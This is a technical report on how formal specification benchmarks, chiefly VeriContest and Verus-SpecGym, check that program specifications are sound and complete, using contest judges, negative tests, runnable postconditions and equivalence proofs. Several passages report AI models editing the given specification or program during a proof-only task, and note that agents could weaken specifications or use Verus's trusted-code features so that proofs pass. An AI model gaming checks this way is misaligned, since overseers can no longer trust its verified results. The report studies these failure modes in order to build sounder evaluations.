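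A loose postcondition can hide a mistake in the precondition. Xie and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specification, program and proof for LeetCode 34, which asks for the first and last positions of a target in a sorted array. The model wrote a correct program with two binary searches, but its postcondition required only that the result have two elements. Verus accepted the proof, and the program passed every test. The precondition was also wrong, because it didn't require the array to be sorted. That omission would normally make the proof of a binary search fail, but this postcondition required so little that the proof didn't need the ordering.

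### How reliable a judge's verdict is

The soundness argument holds only if the program is right on every valid input, but a judge tests it on a finite number of them and sometimes accepts wrong programs. *Codehacks* (2025) describes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues ran additional, randomly generated tests on 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems from AtCoder, another competition site. They found at least one wrong solution for 43.1% of the problems.

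The 43.1% figure is the share of problems with at least one wrong accepted solution. Each problem had about 577 solutions on average, so the share of accepted programs that are wrong could be much lower. Liu and colleagues released 3,043 of the wrong programs as a dataset, which is about 0.6% of all the solutions they tested. The true share is higher because the dataset contains only some of the wrong programs. At a rate of 0.6%, about six of VeriContest's 1,006 programs would be wrong. The comparison is rough because VeriContest uses other sites and its agent takes its algorithms from top-rated solutions, which are probably more reliable than the average submission.

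Random tests also miss subtle errors. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) presents 324 wrong programs, chosen so that random testing alone is not enough to show that they are wrong. The selection favored programs that had passed a contest's initial tests before experts found a counterexample, and programs by highly rated contestants. Even skilled programmers, then, write wrong programs that pass a judge's tests at first.

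Codeforces' hacks provide more examples. For each of their 581 problems, Agarwal and colleagues collected wrong outputs that a specification should reject, with a median of 29 per problem. Most came from hacks of programs that had already passed the official tests. The median is not an error rate, because Agarwal and colleagues kept only problems with at least five such outputs. The hacked programs had also passed only the tests that existed at the time. If Codeforces has since added the successful hacks to its tests, a program submitted today has to pass those too.

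A special judge can itself be wrong. *CodeHacker* improved the checkers in its dataset because weak ones gave false verdicts.

Submitting a program to the live site is still better than the usual alternative, running it on a public collection of tests. *CodeHacker* reports that the tests in one such collection, CodeContests, rejected only 76.3% of the wrong solutions to problems with ordinary judges and 77.7% of those to problems with special judges. Xie and colleagues avoided this weakness by submitting every reference program to LeetCode or Codeforces.

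The judge and Verus should also check the same code. This is harder to ensure on Codeforces, where a submitted program reads and prints text, while a VeriContest specification describes a function with typed inputs and outputs. Other code has to read the text, call the function and print the result. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* found that 439 of 500 Codeforces problems put several test cases into a single input, so this code may also have to separate them. If this code also solved part of the problem, such as by sorting the array before calling the function, the judge would accept the whole program while the specification covered an easier problem.

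Agarwal and colleagues did a similar conversion, turning Codeforces' text tests into typed values. They accepted a converter only if converting each test to typed values and back reproduced the original text exactly. Xie and colleagues describe no separate check on this surrounding code.

### Errors that the program and the specification share

A wrong program that the judge accepts must still pass the verifier. Suppose c gives a wrong answer to a valid input x that P allows. If Verus accepts the proof, Q must accept the wrong answer c(x), so the specification is certainly incomplete. If Q also rejects a right answer to x, the specification is unsound as well.

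Suppose the array search should return −1 for an empty array, but the program returns 0 and the hidden tests contain no empty array. If the specification correctly requires −1, the proof fails and the author discovers the bug that the judge missed. The proof succeeds only if the specification permits 0. If the specification requires 0, the verifier will reject every correct program.

A program that is wrong on some input can be proved to meet its specification only if the specification is also wrong on that input, or if the precondition excludes the input from the proof. If different people write the program and the specification from the problem statement, they are unlikely to make matching mistakes on a rare input, though they may if the statement is ambiguous. If one person writes both, a single misunderstanding can produce both mistakes.

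VeriContest is somewhere in between, because one agent writes both the specification and the code but takes the algorithm from other people's solutions. The hidden tests also limit any shared misreading of the problem mainly to unusual inputs, because one that affected ordinary inputs would make the judge reject the program.

Proof repair can also leave a specification that describes the program instead of the problem. When Verus rejects a proof, an agent can repair the proof, or it can change the specification until the program satisfies it. Xie and colleagues say that their agent repairs proofs repeatedly, but they don't say whether it must keep the specification unchanged.

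In one task, Xie and colleagues gave models a specification and a program and asked only for the proof, but the models sometimes changed the specification or the program. These changes accounted for 36.0% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 29.0% of those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 26.0% of those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Xie and colleagues could reject these answers automatically because they had the originals. During the benchmark's construction there is no original to compare with, so the experts who read the finished specification have to notice any such change.

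For the 91 seed problems, the experts wrote each specification before the program, which makes this kind of adjustment less likely. SWE-Proof's specifications are less independent of the code than those from either method, because its agent sees the developers' fix when writing them.

### What Verus takes on trust

The argument also depends on the proof being genuine. Verus has several features that let a programmer assume something without proving it, because most real projects verify only part of their code. Xie and colleagues run Verus with a flag called `--no-cheating`, which forbids four of them. One is the `assume` command described earlier. The other three are:

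- `admit` makes Verus accept whatever remains to prove at that point.
- `external_body` makes Verus trust a function's specification and ignore the code inside the function.
- `assume_specification` gives an existing function, such as one from Rust's standard library, a specification that Verus trusts.

The Verus guide's chapter *Calling unverified code from verified code* illustrates `external_body` with a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers in a loop. The code is correct but has no loop invariants, so Verus would normally reject it. With `external_body`, Verus accepts it and would accept any other code in its place.

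A benchmark that let agents mark functions as `external_body` would lose its evidence of soundness. An agent could mark the correct binary search this way and give it the postcondition that omits the −1 case. The judge would accept the program and Verus would accept the file, although no program can satisfy that specification.

Some assumptions remain even with the flag. Verus comes with a library, vstd, that uses `assume_specification` to describe much of Rust's standard library, and programs normally import these descriptions. Many VeriContest problems involve arrays. The solution to LeetCode 34, for example, takes and returns Rust's array type, `Vec`, so its proof relies on vstd's description of `Vec` being correct.

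Termination is a smaller gap. A program that never finishes never returns a wrong answer, so without a termination check it could satisfy any postcondition. Verus normally requires a `decreases` clause, which names a quantity that shrinks with each pass of a loop or each recursive call. According to the *Attributes* chapter of the Verus guide, a programmer can turn this requirement off, and Verus does not check that the functions a program calls also terminate. Xie and colleagues do not include this setting in their list of four constructs. The judge largely covers the gap, because a program that ran forever on a hidden test would exceed the time limit.

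Verus itself could also contain errors. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) gives the first mathematical proof that a significant part of Verus' design is sound, meaning here that its rules do not let a program with undefined behaviour pass. The machine-checked proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq, covers a simplified model of Rust. It concentrates on types that Verus adds for pointers and shared data, which ordinary competition solutions rarely need.

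Hance and colleagues list several things that their proof leaves out:

- Verus translates Rust code into logical formulas, and they describe this translation as "entirely trusted code".
- The solvers that Verus relies on, such as Z3, have no correctness proofs of their own. They also do not output a proof that a second program could check.
- Verus assumes its descriptions of `Vec` and `HashMap` without proof.
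- Verus removes the proof annotations before it compiles a program. A bug in this step could, for example, delete an infinite loop and so change what the program does.

A fault in any of these parts could make Verus accept a false proof, but it would damage a benchmark entry only if it affected that particular program and hid a real mismatch with its specification. Xie and colleagues report no correction that they trace to a fault in Verus, but they corrected 132 specifications for other reasons. Trust in the verifier is probably one of the safer parts of the argument. The assumption that each input has one right answer needs more scrutiny, because it is false for some problems and neither the judge nor Verus detects this.

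| Premise | What it contributes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The judged program is right on every valid input | Its output is a right answer, so a postcondition that accepts the output accepts at least one right answer | The hidden tests or the checker miss an error, and the specification contains a matching one or excludes the input |
| The precondition allows only valid inputs | Correct programs have to satisfy the postcondition only on inputs they must handle | The precondition omits a limit or an ordering requirement that the judged program does not need |
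| Each input has one right answer | The result for one program extends to every correct program | The problem allows several answers and the postcondition accepts only some of them |
| The program and the specification come from independent sources | The two are unlikely to contain the same mistake | One agent writes both, or changes the specification until the proof succeeds |
| The judge and Verus examine the same code | Both results apply to one program | Unverified code around the function does part of the work |
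| The proof contains no shortcuts | The program really satisfies the specification, given a correct verifier | An author uses `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` or `assume_specification`; `--no-cheating` forbids all four |
| Verus, its solver and its library descriptions are correct | Acceptance means that the proof is valid | A bug in the translation or the solver, or a false description of a library function |

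## Testing whether a specification rejects wrong answers

A proof that code meets its postcondition does not show whether the postcondition is too loose, meaning that it also accepts wrong answers. Benchmark makers therefore write negative tests, each pairing a valid input with a wrong output, and check whether the specification rejects them. They combine these with positive tests, which pair a valid input with a correct output that the specification should accept.

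A specification needs both positive tests, which check that it accepts correct outputs, and negative tests, which check that it rejects wrong ones, because a postcondition that is always true passes every positive test and one that is always false passes every negative test. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write specifications for existing Dafny programs, with a reward that grows with the share of wrong outputs a specification rejects. Normally the model earns this reward only if Dafny also verifies the program. When they removed this condition, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before this training.

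A specification is incomplete if it accepts even one wrong output. Rejecting every negative test is much weaker evidence that it is complete, because most problems have more wrong outputs than anyone could list, and the result depends heavily on which ones the tests include. The tests can also be hard to run, because a specification is a logical formula that may refer to every integer or every possible list, so a computer can't simply run it like a program.

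### Using the verifier to run the tests

In the 2024 paper, Lahiri proposed giving the job to the verifier, a method called symbolic specification testing. Take a test with input i and right output o. Replace the body of the program with a single step that assigns o to the result, and ask Dafny to verify this against the postcondition Q:

{true} x := i; y := o {Q(x, y)}

If the proof succeeds, Q accepts the test. The next step is to change o to a wrong output and attempt the proof again, which should now fail. The completeness score is the share of changed outputs for which the proof fails, with up to five changed outputs per test. The changes are simple: flipping a Boolean, adding or subtracting a number between 1 and 10, replacing or appending a character, and dropping or inserting an array element.

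One task in Lahiri's data is to find the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer is 4 and 5, in either order. GPT-4's postcondition required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and no element to occur twice in the result. It rejects [6], because 6 is missing from the second array. But it accepts [4] or [5] alone, because it doesn't require the result to contain all the shared elements. For the same reason, a program that always returned an empty list would verify. The specification scored 0.6, although human reviewers had labelled it strong. Requiring an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both arrays rules out these incomplete results.

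Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Its scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels, with specifications labelled strong generally scoring above 0.66 and weak ones below. Besides the one for the shared-elements task, the tool exposed at least two more specifications that were labelled strong but were too loose. One was for a task that asks for the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so an answer of a million would usually pass. The tests also contained mistakes. Someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed.

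The method counts a failed proof as a rejection, which is risky because a verifier can also fail to prove something true. To address this, Lahiri's tool tries wrong outputs only after proving that the specification accepts all the right ones. The two proofs differ in a single value, so a failure probably comes from that value, though Lahiri presents this as a conjecture. *Spec-Harness* uses the same scheme with up to five changed outputs, but avoids the problem by counting a rejection only when the verifier *proves* that the postcondition excludes the output.

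A bigger difficulty is that verifiers are often bad at concrete cases that an ordinary program could check immediately. To show that 97 is prime, the solver must check every possible divisor up to 96. If a specification uses a recursive function to count the true values in an array, the solver must unfold the function once per element. Feng and colleagues tried symbolic testing in Lean, where solvers can handle fewer of the proofs, and found that even simple cases took a lot of computation.

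### Turning a postcondition into a program

The alternative is to translate the formula into code and run it. Comparisons and words such as "and" and "or" carry over directly. "For every i from 0 to n − 1" becomes a loop that stops at the first counterexample, and "there is an i" becomes a loop that stops at the first example. The postcondition of the array search, with array a, target k and result r, turns into this:

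```
accepts(a, k, r):
    if r == -1:
        for i from 0 to n-1:
            if a[i] == k:  return false
        return true
    if r < 0 or r >= n:  return false
    if a[r] != k:        return false
    for i from 0 to r-1:
        if a[i] == k:  return false
    return true
```

For the input [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with target 20, the output 3 is wrong. The last loop finds a 20 at position 1 and correctly returns false. If the specification lacked the clause about earlier positions, the function would lack that loop and return true, which would show that the clause is missing. The function is slower than a binary search, but it only has to run on tests.

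Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe, a tool that translates Verus postconditions into Rust in this way. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus's existing `exec_spec` mechanism, which originally handled basic types, the length and elements of a sequence, and statements about one variable within a fixed range. They added support for sets, maps, multisets (sets that count repeats), and statements about several variables at once, each with its own range.

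Verus can also prove that the runnable version matches the original formula. Agarwal and colleagues skip this proof because it sometimes fails even when the code is good enough for a test. Without the proof, faults such as arithmetic overflows can still occur, but they stop the run with an error.

Huang and colleagues also translate the precondition and check the whole implication P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y). Because the implication is true whenever P is false, a negative test can expose a precondition that excludes too many inputs. Their example is a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. If the precondition requires a non-empty array, the specification accepts 99 as the result for an empty one, so the test fails, whereas a check of Q alone would miss the error.

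### Where VeriContest's wrong answers come from

To create valid inputs for VeriContest's tests, Xie and colleagues ask a model for a program that generates them, together with a proof, rather than for the inputs themselves. The problem's precondition P serves as the generator's postcondition, and Verus must verify the generator, so every input it produces satisfies P. Some generators have several modes, such as inserting, removing or swapping array elements while keeping the array sorted. Others target likely mistakes by producing inputs with the smallest and largest sizes, many duplicates, or numbers close to overflow. The reference program then computes the outputs. The resulting positive tests average 246.4 per problem and together execute 99.60% of the lines in the reference code.

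The proof shows only that the inputs satisfy the precondition P, so a mistake in P also affects the tests. If P for the array search wrongly excludes arrays with repeats, the tests will never include one, and they can't reveal that the postcondition fails to require the first matching position. Xie and colleagues leave preconditions to human reviewers, arguing that they are simple enough to check by reading.

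For the wrong outputs, they aim at ten negative tests for every positive one and use three sources:

- **Faulty programs written by a model.** The model receives the problem and the reference program and writes five subtly broken variants, each with a different kind of mistake, such as an off-by-one error, a wrong comparison or a missing edge case. Xie and colleagues keep a variant only if it passes some of the positive tests but not all of them. Every input on which it disagrees with the reference program becomes a negative test.
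- **Mechanical edits to the code.** A tool called cargo-mutants swaps operators, negates conditions and replaces return values. Together with the model's variants, these edits supply up to eight negative tests per positive test.
- **Direct changes to the right output.** A script adds 1 or 100 to a number, reverses a list, swaps two elements or changes their signs. This fills whatever gap remains.

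The median problem has 2,610 negative tests and 268.5 positive ones. Problems with a yes-or-no answer have far fewer than ten negative tests per positive test, because each input has only one wrong answer.

A faulty program tends to produce plausible outputs that have the right length and a sensible range but are wrong because of a specific bug. Changing a correct output directly takes less work but produces cruder errors. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with up to five mechanical edits per task and asks a model for subtler bugs only when needed. In *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a set of postconditions counts as complete if it distinguishes the original program from every faulty variant, though the paper calls this measure an "operational proxy" for how much behaviour the postconditions cover.

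Huang and colleagues choose wrong outputs that target the usual gaps in specifications. For the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], they use 14 (the sum), 100 (far too large) and 3 (an element, but not the largest). A postcondition that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts the other two. Even if a specification rejects every wrong output, the tests may have missed a weakness, so the researchers ask a model to look for wrong behaviour that the specification would still accept. If the model describes any, they generate more tests aimed at it.

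### Sixty incomplete postconditions

Post2Exe could translate 854 of VeriContest's 1,006 postconditions (84.9%). Of these, 60 (7.0%) were incomplete, and Xie and colleagues sent them back to the agent for revision. All 60 belonged to entries that combine accepted code with a proof, so having both does not guarantee that a postcondition is complete.

One was LeetCode 34, which asks for the first and last positions of a target in a sorted array, or [−1, −1] if the target is absent. The original postcondition made these demands:

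- The result has exactly two elements.
- If the target does not occur, both elements are −1.
- If the first element is −1, the target does not occur.
- If the first element is 0 or more, it is the first position of the target, and it is no greater than the second element.
- If the second element is 0 or more, it is the last position of the target.
- Either both elements are −1 or neither is.

For [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with target 20, the right answer is [1, 3], but the postcondition accepts [−9, −8]. This answer meets the first and last conditions because it has two elements and neither is −1. The other conditions hold because each begins with an "if" that is false here: the target does occur, −9 is not −1, and neither element is 0 or more.

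The clauses do not cover negative numbers other than −1, although each one reads like a sensible description of the answer. The fix was to require each element to be either −1 or at least 0. Then, if the target occurs, the first element cannot be −1, so it must be at least 0, and the fourth clause requires it to be the right position.

The old specification also made the proof easier, since a program that checked only whether the target was present could return [−9, −8] without finding its position. Hardly anyone would write such a program by mistake, but a model rewarded for verified programs might well write one.

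Some of the 60 could be false alarms, because a negative test may contain a second right answer. But few of the problems allow several right answers, so most of the 60 are probably real errors.

### Formulas that cannot be run

Post2Exe could not translate the other 152 postconditions, and people reviewed them by hand. Some contain an unbounded quantifier, such as "for every integer m" with no range given, which would require a loop that never ends. Others make statements about every possible sequence or use placeholder helper functions that Post2Exe can't execute.

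A tool can sometimes find a missing range. Feng and colleagues extended a Lean testing tool to search the formula's inequalities for expressions that might serve as a limit. If the formula includes the condition that i is less than the size of the array, the tool uses Lean to prove that this size is a valid upper bound, then tries every i below it.

A finite range does not help much when the statement is about sequences. AlgoVeri's postcondition for the longest increasing subsequence requires that no valid choice of positions be longer than the result. A list of n numbers has 2ⁿ possible choices. With 20 numbers there are about a million, which a computer can check, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer.

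Harder problems often ask for the best of many possible arrangements, and the natural way to specify this is to say that no other arrangement is better. Xie and colleagues found that the share of postconditions Post2Exe could not translate rises with difficulty:

| Problems | Postconditions that could not be translated |
|---|---|
| LeetCode Easy | 5.3% |
| LeetCode Medium | 12.3% |
| LeetCode Hard | 18.0% |
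| Codeforces, rated up to 1,300 | 27% |
| Codeforces, rated 1,400 or more | 41% |

These rates imply that automatic tests covered about 91% of the LeetCode postconditions but only about 70% of the Codeforces ones. The untested postconditions tend to be the most intricate, and errors in them are probably the easiest to overlook. Huang and colleagues drop any Dafny method whose specification cannot be run, so their results do not cover such specifications.

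Authors could avoid the problem by writing only formulas that are easy to run, but the easiest postcondition to run is often one that recomputes the answer and compares. Such a postcondition repeats an algorithm, and can repeat its mistakes, instead of stating what a right answer is. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a system in which a model plans a Lean postcondition before writing it. Its instructions at this stage are to ignore computability and to avoid any equation that has the result on one side and a computation of it on the other. The model also receives a description of what each negative test targets. This should help it write a tighter postcondition, but it makes passing those same tests weaker evidence.

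### Searching for a second acceptable answer

LeetProof, the system by Feng and colleagues, tests a specification before any program exists. A model writes a draft specification and about ten test cases, and another model reviews the draft. For each test case, with input i and right output o, the system then makes three checks:

1. The precondition accepts i.
2. The postcondition accepts o as the output for i.
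3. The postcondition accepts no other output for i.

The system uses property-based testing instead of trying to prove these statements. It generates many values and looks for one that makes a statement false. For the third check, it first picks random outputs, then makes small changes to o that depend on its type. It flips a Boolean, changes a number slightly, swaps the two halves of a pair, or changes, inserts or deletes an element of a list. If the search finds no counterexample, the system inserts Lean's `sorry` placeholder and moves on, which is harmless because the checks are not part of the final proof.

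Feng and colleagues illustrate the third check with LeetCode 1752, the problem of deciding whether an array is a rotation of a sorted array. For [1, 2, 3] the right answer is true. A draft postcondition requires that if the result is true, the array is such a rotation. It accepts true for this input, so the second check passes. But it also accepts false, because it requires nothing when the result is false. A program that always returned false would therefore satisfy this specification on every input. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" makes the postcondition reject false for [1, 2, 3].

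Huang and colleagues found a reference specification with the same mistake as Lahiri's shared-elements task and LeetCode 1276, the burger problem, where VeriContest's reviewers had to correct it. The method reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The specification requires such an item to exist if the answer is true, but doesn't require the answer to be true if the item exists. It rejected only 2 of 8 wrong outputs, and the other six answered false although the item was in the list. A model tried to improve the specification by adding the missing requirement, but did so only for the first item in the list. That version rejected 5 of the 8 and accepted the three where the item was further down the list.

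LeetProof's third check, like VeriContest's negative tests, assumes that each input has exactly one right answer. In the shared-elements task, [4, 5] and [5, 4] are both right, so the check would flag a correct postcondition. Lahiri considered and rejected a similar check partly for this reason.

Feng and colleagues knowingly assume that each task has one right answer, since typical LeetCode tasks do. The assumption can still make a specification unsound, because the easiest way to satisfy the check is to add a rule that the problem never stated, such as requiring the shared elements in ascending order. Feng and colleagues attribute the unstated restrictions in two of LeetProof's 188 generated specifications to a preference for specifications with a single answer.

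On the whole, the tests were useful and took little effort. They found errors in published benchmarks and in two specifications that the reviewing model had approved. But three wrong specifications passed every check. Each was too strict in some edge case (one mistakenly applied an input limit to the output), and none of the roughly ten test cases covered it. Trying more wrong outputs would not have exposed these errors, because the missing tests were positive ones, which check that a specification accepts correct outputs.

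### Tests made by rival programmers

Verus-SpecGym, by Agarwal and colleagues, evaluates specifications that models write for 581 Codeforces problems. The model writes only the precondition and the postcondition, with no program and no proof, and there is no reference specification to compare with. The tests decide everything, and they cover both halves of the specification. For the array search, each of the four faults from the beginning of this report fails a different group of tests:

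| Group | Example | Fault it exposes | Median tests per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs, which P must accept | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | P requires each element to be greater than the last | 97 |
| Invalid inputs, which P must reject | [3, 2, 3] | P does not require the array to be sorted | 12 |
| Right outputs, which Q must accept | −1 for target 24 | Q leaves out the −1 case | 93 |
| Wrong outputs, which Q must reject | 3 for target 20 | Q does not require the first position | 29 |

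Codeforces' official tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Agarwal and colleagues get wrong outputs and invalid inputs mainly from hacks, the inputs that contestants submit to break each other's programs. If the hacked program gives a wrong output, the input and that output become a negative test. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the input becomes a test of the precondition.

Agarwal and colleagues keep invalid inputs that are well formed but break a rule of the problem. They discard text that cannot be converted into an input for the specification, such as text with the word "hello" where a number belongs. For example, one problem gives a list of stick lengths and promises that four of the sticks can form a rectangle. An input with a stick of length −1 is worth keeping, and so is one in which all the sticks have different lengths.

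VeriContest's generators produce only inputs that satisfy the precondition, so they cannot produce tests with invalid inputs. Wang and colleagues include 2,897 invalid inputs in VerusEval, but they validate the labels against a reference specification and its program, so a mistake in the reference can end up in the tests. Codeforces' verdicts, by contrast, come from the people who set the problem.

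The system first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts the test, and also to try to prove that the specification rejects it. A failed proof never decides the test, so if both attempts fail, the system compiles the specification with the extended `exec_spec` and runs it. Proofs decide many of the tests of preconditions, which are often simple limits on the input. Tests of postconditions have to be run this way much more often. A few tests remain undecided because the run exceeds its time or memory limit.

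Limits in the tool could make good specifications fail. But they don't prevent a specification from passing for at least 86% of the problems, because at least one model wrote a specification for each of these that the system could evaluate and that passed every test.

### What the tests that must be rejected change

Each model had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. It could run its draft on three sample tests, but a good specification accepts all three, so the model had no examples of what to reject. The table shows how many problems each model solved when counting only the tests a specification must accept, and how many it solved when counting all four groups of tests.

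| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should | Share of the first group lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 12% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 13% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's score falls from 77% to 58% when the tests include cases that a specification must reject. A quarter of its specifications that handled every valid input and right output also accepted something they should have rejected. Adding these cases also widens its gap behind Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 6 points to 20.

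One faulty specification by GPT-5.3-Codex shows why hacks make good negative tests. The task is to split all the whole numbers from l to r into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor above 1. The specification required that the numbers lie in the range, that none appear twice, and that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. The last condition is necessary but too weak. For the numbers 3 to 6, a hacked program had returned the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6). The specification accepted this answer, although 3 divides both 3 and 6.

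Small random changes to a correct answer would probably have missed this error. One correct answer, (3, 4) and (5, 6), uses every number in the range exactly once, so changing any single number either repeats another or leaves the range, and the specification rejects both. A test has to swap numbers between pairs so that every rule holds except the one about common divisors, as a contestant's buggy program had done.

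In the stick problem, the program has to choose the rectangle with the smallest value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. Sticks of length 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1 and 5 can form three rectangles. The 1 by 2 rectangle has the value 6²/2 = 18, the 2 by 8 rectangle has 20²/16 = 25, and the 1 by 8 rectangle has 18²/8 = 40.5. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition checked that the sticks form a rectangle but not that it has the smallest value, so it would accept all three. Kimi K2.6's postcondition did not even require the lengths to come from the input.

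Other errors were in the preconditions. One problem gives n rectangles and guarantees that at least n − 1 of them share a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that check each rectangle's coordinates but omit this guarantee, which a correct program may need for its proof.

### How many tests are enough

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how many of these failures a smaller set of tests would have caught. Suppose a group contains T tests and a faulty specification passes p of them. If someone picks k of the T tests at random, the chance that at least one exposes the fault is:

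1 − C(p, k) / C(T, k)

Here C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests from p. Suppose a problem has 29 negative tests, the median number, and a specification wrongly accepts 3 of their outputs. Ten tests chosen at random would have about a 73% chance of catching the error. If the specification wrongly accepts only one output, the chance falls to 10 in 29, or about 34%.

Across all the models' specifications, the first few tests make the biggest difference. After roughly 25 to 50 tests per group, more tests add little, because most of them repeat kinds of failure that earlier tests already caught. The tests of right outputs level off more slowly, and still reveal errors in some models' specifications at 50 to 75 tests.

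This suggests that more tests from the same sources would not change the scores much, but it does not show that the specifications that pass are complete. The calculation includes only errors that the full set of tests catches, so it omits any error that no contestant's program exposed.

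## Proving a specification equivalent to a reference

A specification can pass any number of tests and still be wrong on an input they don't include. If a benchmark includes a reference specification, a prover can try to show that a model's specification agrees with it on every input and output. The proof establishes only that the two specifications agree, so if the reference is wrong, the model's specification is wrong too.

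### Four implications

Call the model's precondition and postcondition P and Q, and those of the reference P₀ and Q₀. In VerusEval, Wang and colleagues break the comparison into four implications and ask Verus to prove each one separately:

| Implication | What a failure suggests | Resulting fault |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | P excludes inputs that the reference allows | Incomplete |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | Q accepts outputs that the reference rejects | Incomplete |
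| P ⇒ P₀ | P allows inputs that the reference excludes | Unsound |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | Q rejects outputs that the reference accepts | Unsound |

If P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀ both hold, any program that satisfies the model's specification also satisfies the reference. P allows every input that P₀ allows, so on those inputs the program's output satisfies Q and therefore Q₀. The model's specification is then complete, and the program is correct if the reference is right. The same reasoning with the two specifications exchanged shows that P ⇒ P₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q make the model's specification sound.

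The shortest-list task from VerusEval, where the generated postcondition did not require the result to come from the collection, shows what happens when one implication fails. The two specifications consist of:

- P and P₀: the collection is not empty.
- Q: the result is as short as the shortest list in the collection.
- Q₀: the result is as short as the shortest list in the collection, and it belongs to the collection.

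The preconditions are identical, so each implies the other. Q₀ ⇒ Q holds because Q₀ includes every requirement in Q, but Q ⇒ Q₀ is false. For the collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the shortest length is 1, so Q accepts [9], while Q₀ rejects it because [9] is not in the collection. The model's specification is therefore sound but incomplete.

A failure shows the direction in which the two specifications differ, but not which of them is wrong. If the reference had been the one missing the membership clause, a correct specification from the model would have failed Q₀ ⇒ Q and looked too strict.

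### Differences on inputs that do not matter

The two implications between postconditions cover all inputs, even those that both preconditions exclude. They are stricter than necessary, because a program may do anything on an excluded input.

In the array search, the reference postcondition requires a found position r to have no element equal to k before it. Suppose a model's postcondition instead requires every element before r to be less than k. In an array in ascending order, these requirements are equivalent, because nothing before the first k can be greater than k. But in [30, 20] with target 20, position 1 satisfies the reference postcondition but not the model's, because 30 is not less than 20. Q₀ ⇒ Q is therefore false, and the comparison fails. Yet exactly the same programs satisfy the two specifications, because both preconditions exclude [30, 20].

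The remedy is to assume a precondition while comparing the postconditions. VERINA, by Ye and colleagues, assumes the reference precondition:

P₀(x) and Q(x, y) ⇒ Q₀(x, y)

P₀(x) and Q₀(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y)

With this guard, [30, 20] no longer counts. Wang and colleagues considered a guarded version but kept the stricter one, even though some equivalent specifications fail it, because each failure can be traced to a single clause. A guarded comparison puts the precondition and the postcondition in the same formula, which makes a failure harder to trace.

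### Why a failed proof is not a counterexample

When Verus attempts one of these proofs, it can succeed, finish without success, or run out of time. Only success is conclusive, because a verifier can fail to prove a true statement.

Suppose one postcondition defines the sum of a list by adding from the front and the other by adding from the back. The two sums are always equal, but proving this for lists of every length takes induction, which Verus does not do unless someone writes out the steps, so the comparison would fail even though the specifications agree. In the shortest-list task, by contrast, the output [9] proves that the implication is false, because Q accepts it and Q₀ does not.

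*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* measures how often provers fail on specifications that are probably right. Researchers with years of experience in theorem proving wrote specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems in the proof assistant Rocq and reviewed each other's work. Six language models then tried to prove that each specification accepts the right outputs in its test cases, about 756 per problem. The models had three attempts at each proof and saw Rocq's error messages between attempts.

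These proofs concern single cases, so they are much easier than a proof of equivalence, but they are still not trivial. One problem is to sort the elements at positions divisible by three and leave the rest alone, which turns [5, 6, 3, 4] into [4, 6, 3, 5]. An ordinary program can check this immediately, whereas a Rocq proof has to show that the second list is a rearrangement of the first and that it meets the conditions on individual positions.

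| Model | Proved the first test | Proved every test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 124 of 164 | 50 (30.49%) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 119 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77 | 0 |

A benchmark that treats every failed proof as a fault in the specification partly measures the prover's ability. Gemini's proofs failed for 114 of the 164 expert specifications, and DeepSeek's failed for all of them. Some of these specifications may contain errors, but errors cannot explain why the number of failures differs so much between models.

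### Proof first, then tests

To evaluate model-written specifications, VERINA first has a language model try to prove each implication in Lean. If it succeeds, the implication holds for all inputs and the check ends. Otherwise, the evaluator substitutes the values from VERINA's test cases and checks the implication on each. Lean can often decide such a case by calculation. If quantifiers remain, property-based testing searches for values that make the implication false.

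Ye and colleagues illustrate the tests with a task that removes the element at index k from an array. The reference precondition requires k to be less than the array's size. If a model writes "less than the size minus one", the specification is incomplete, and a positive test that removes index 4 from a five-element array exposes the mistake because the precondition excludes this valid input. If the model writes "less than the size plus one", the specification is unsound, and a negative test with index 5 exposes the mistake because the precondition allows this invalid input.

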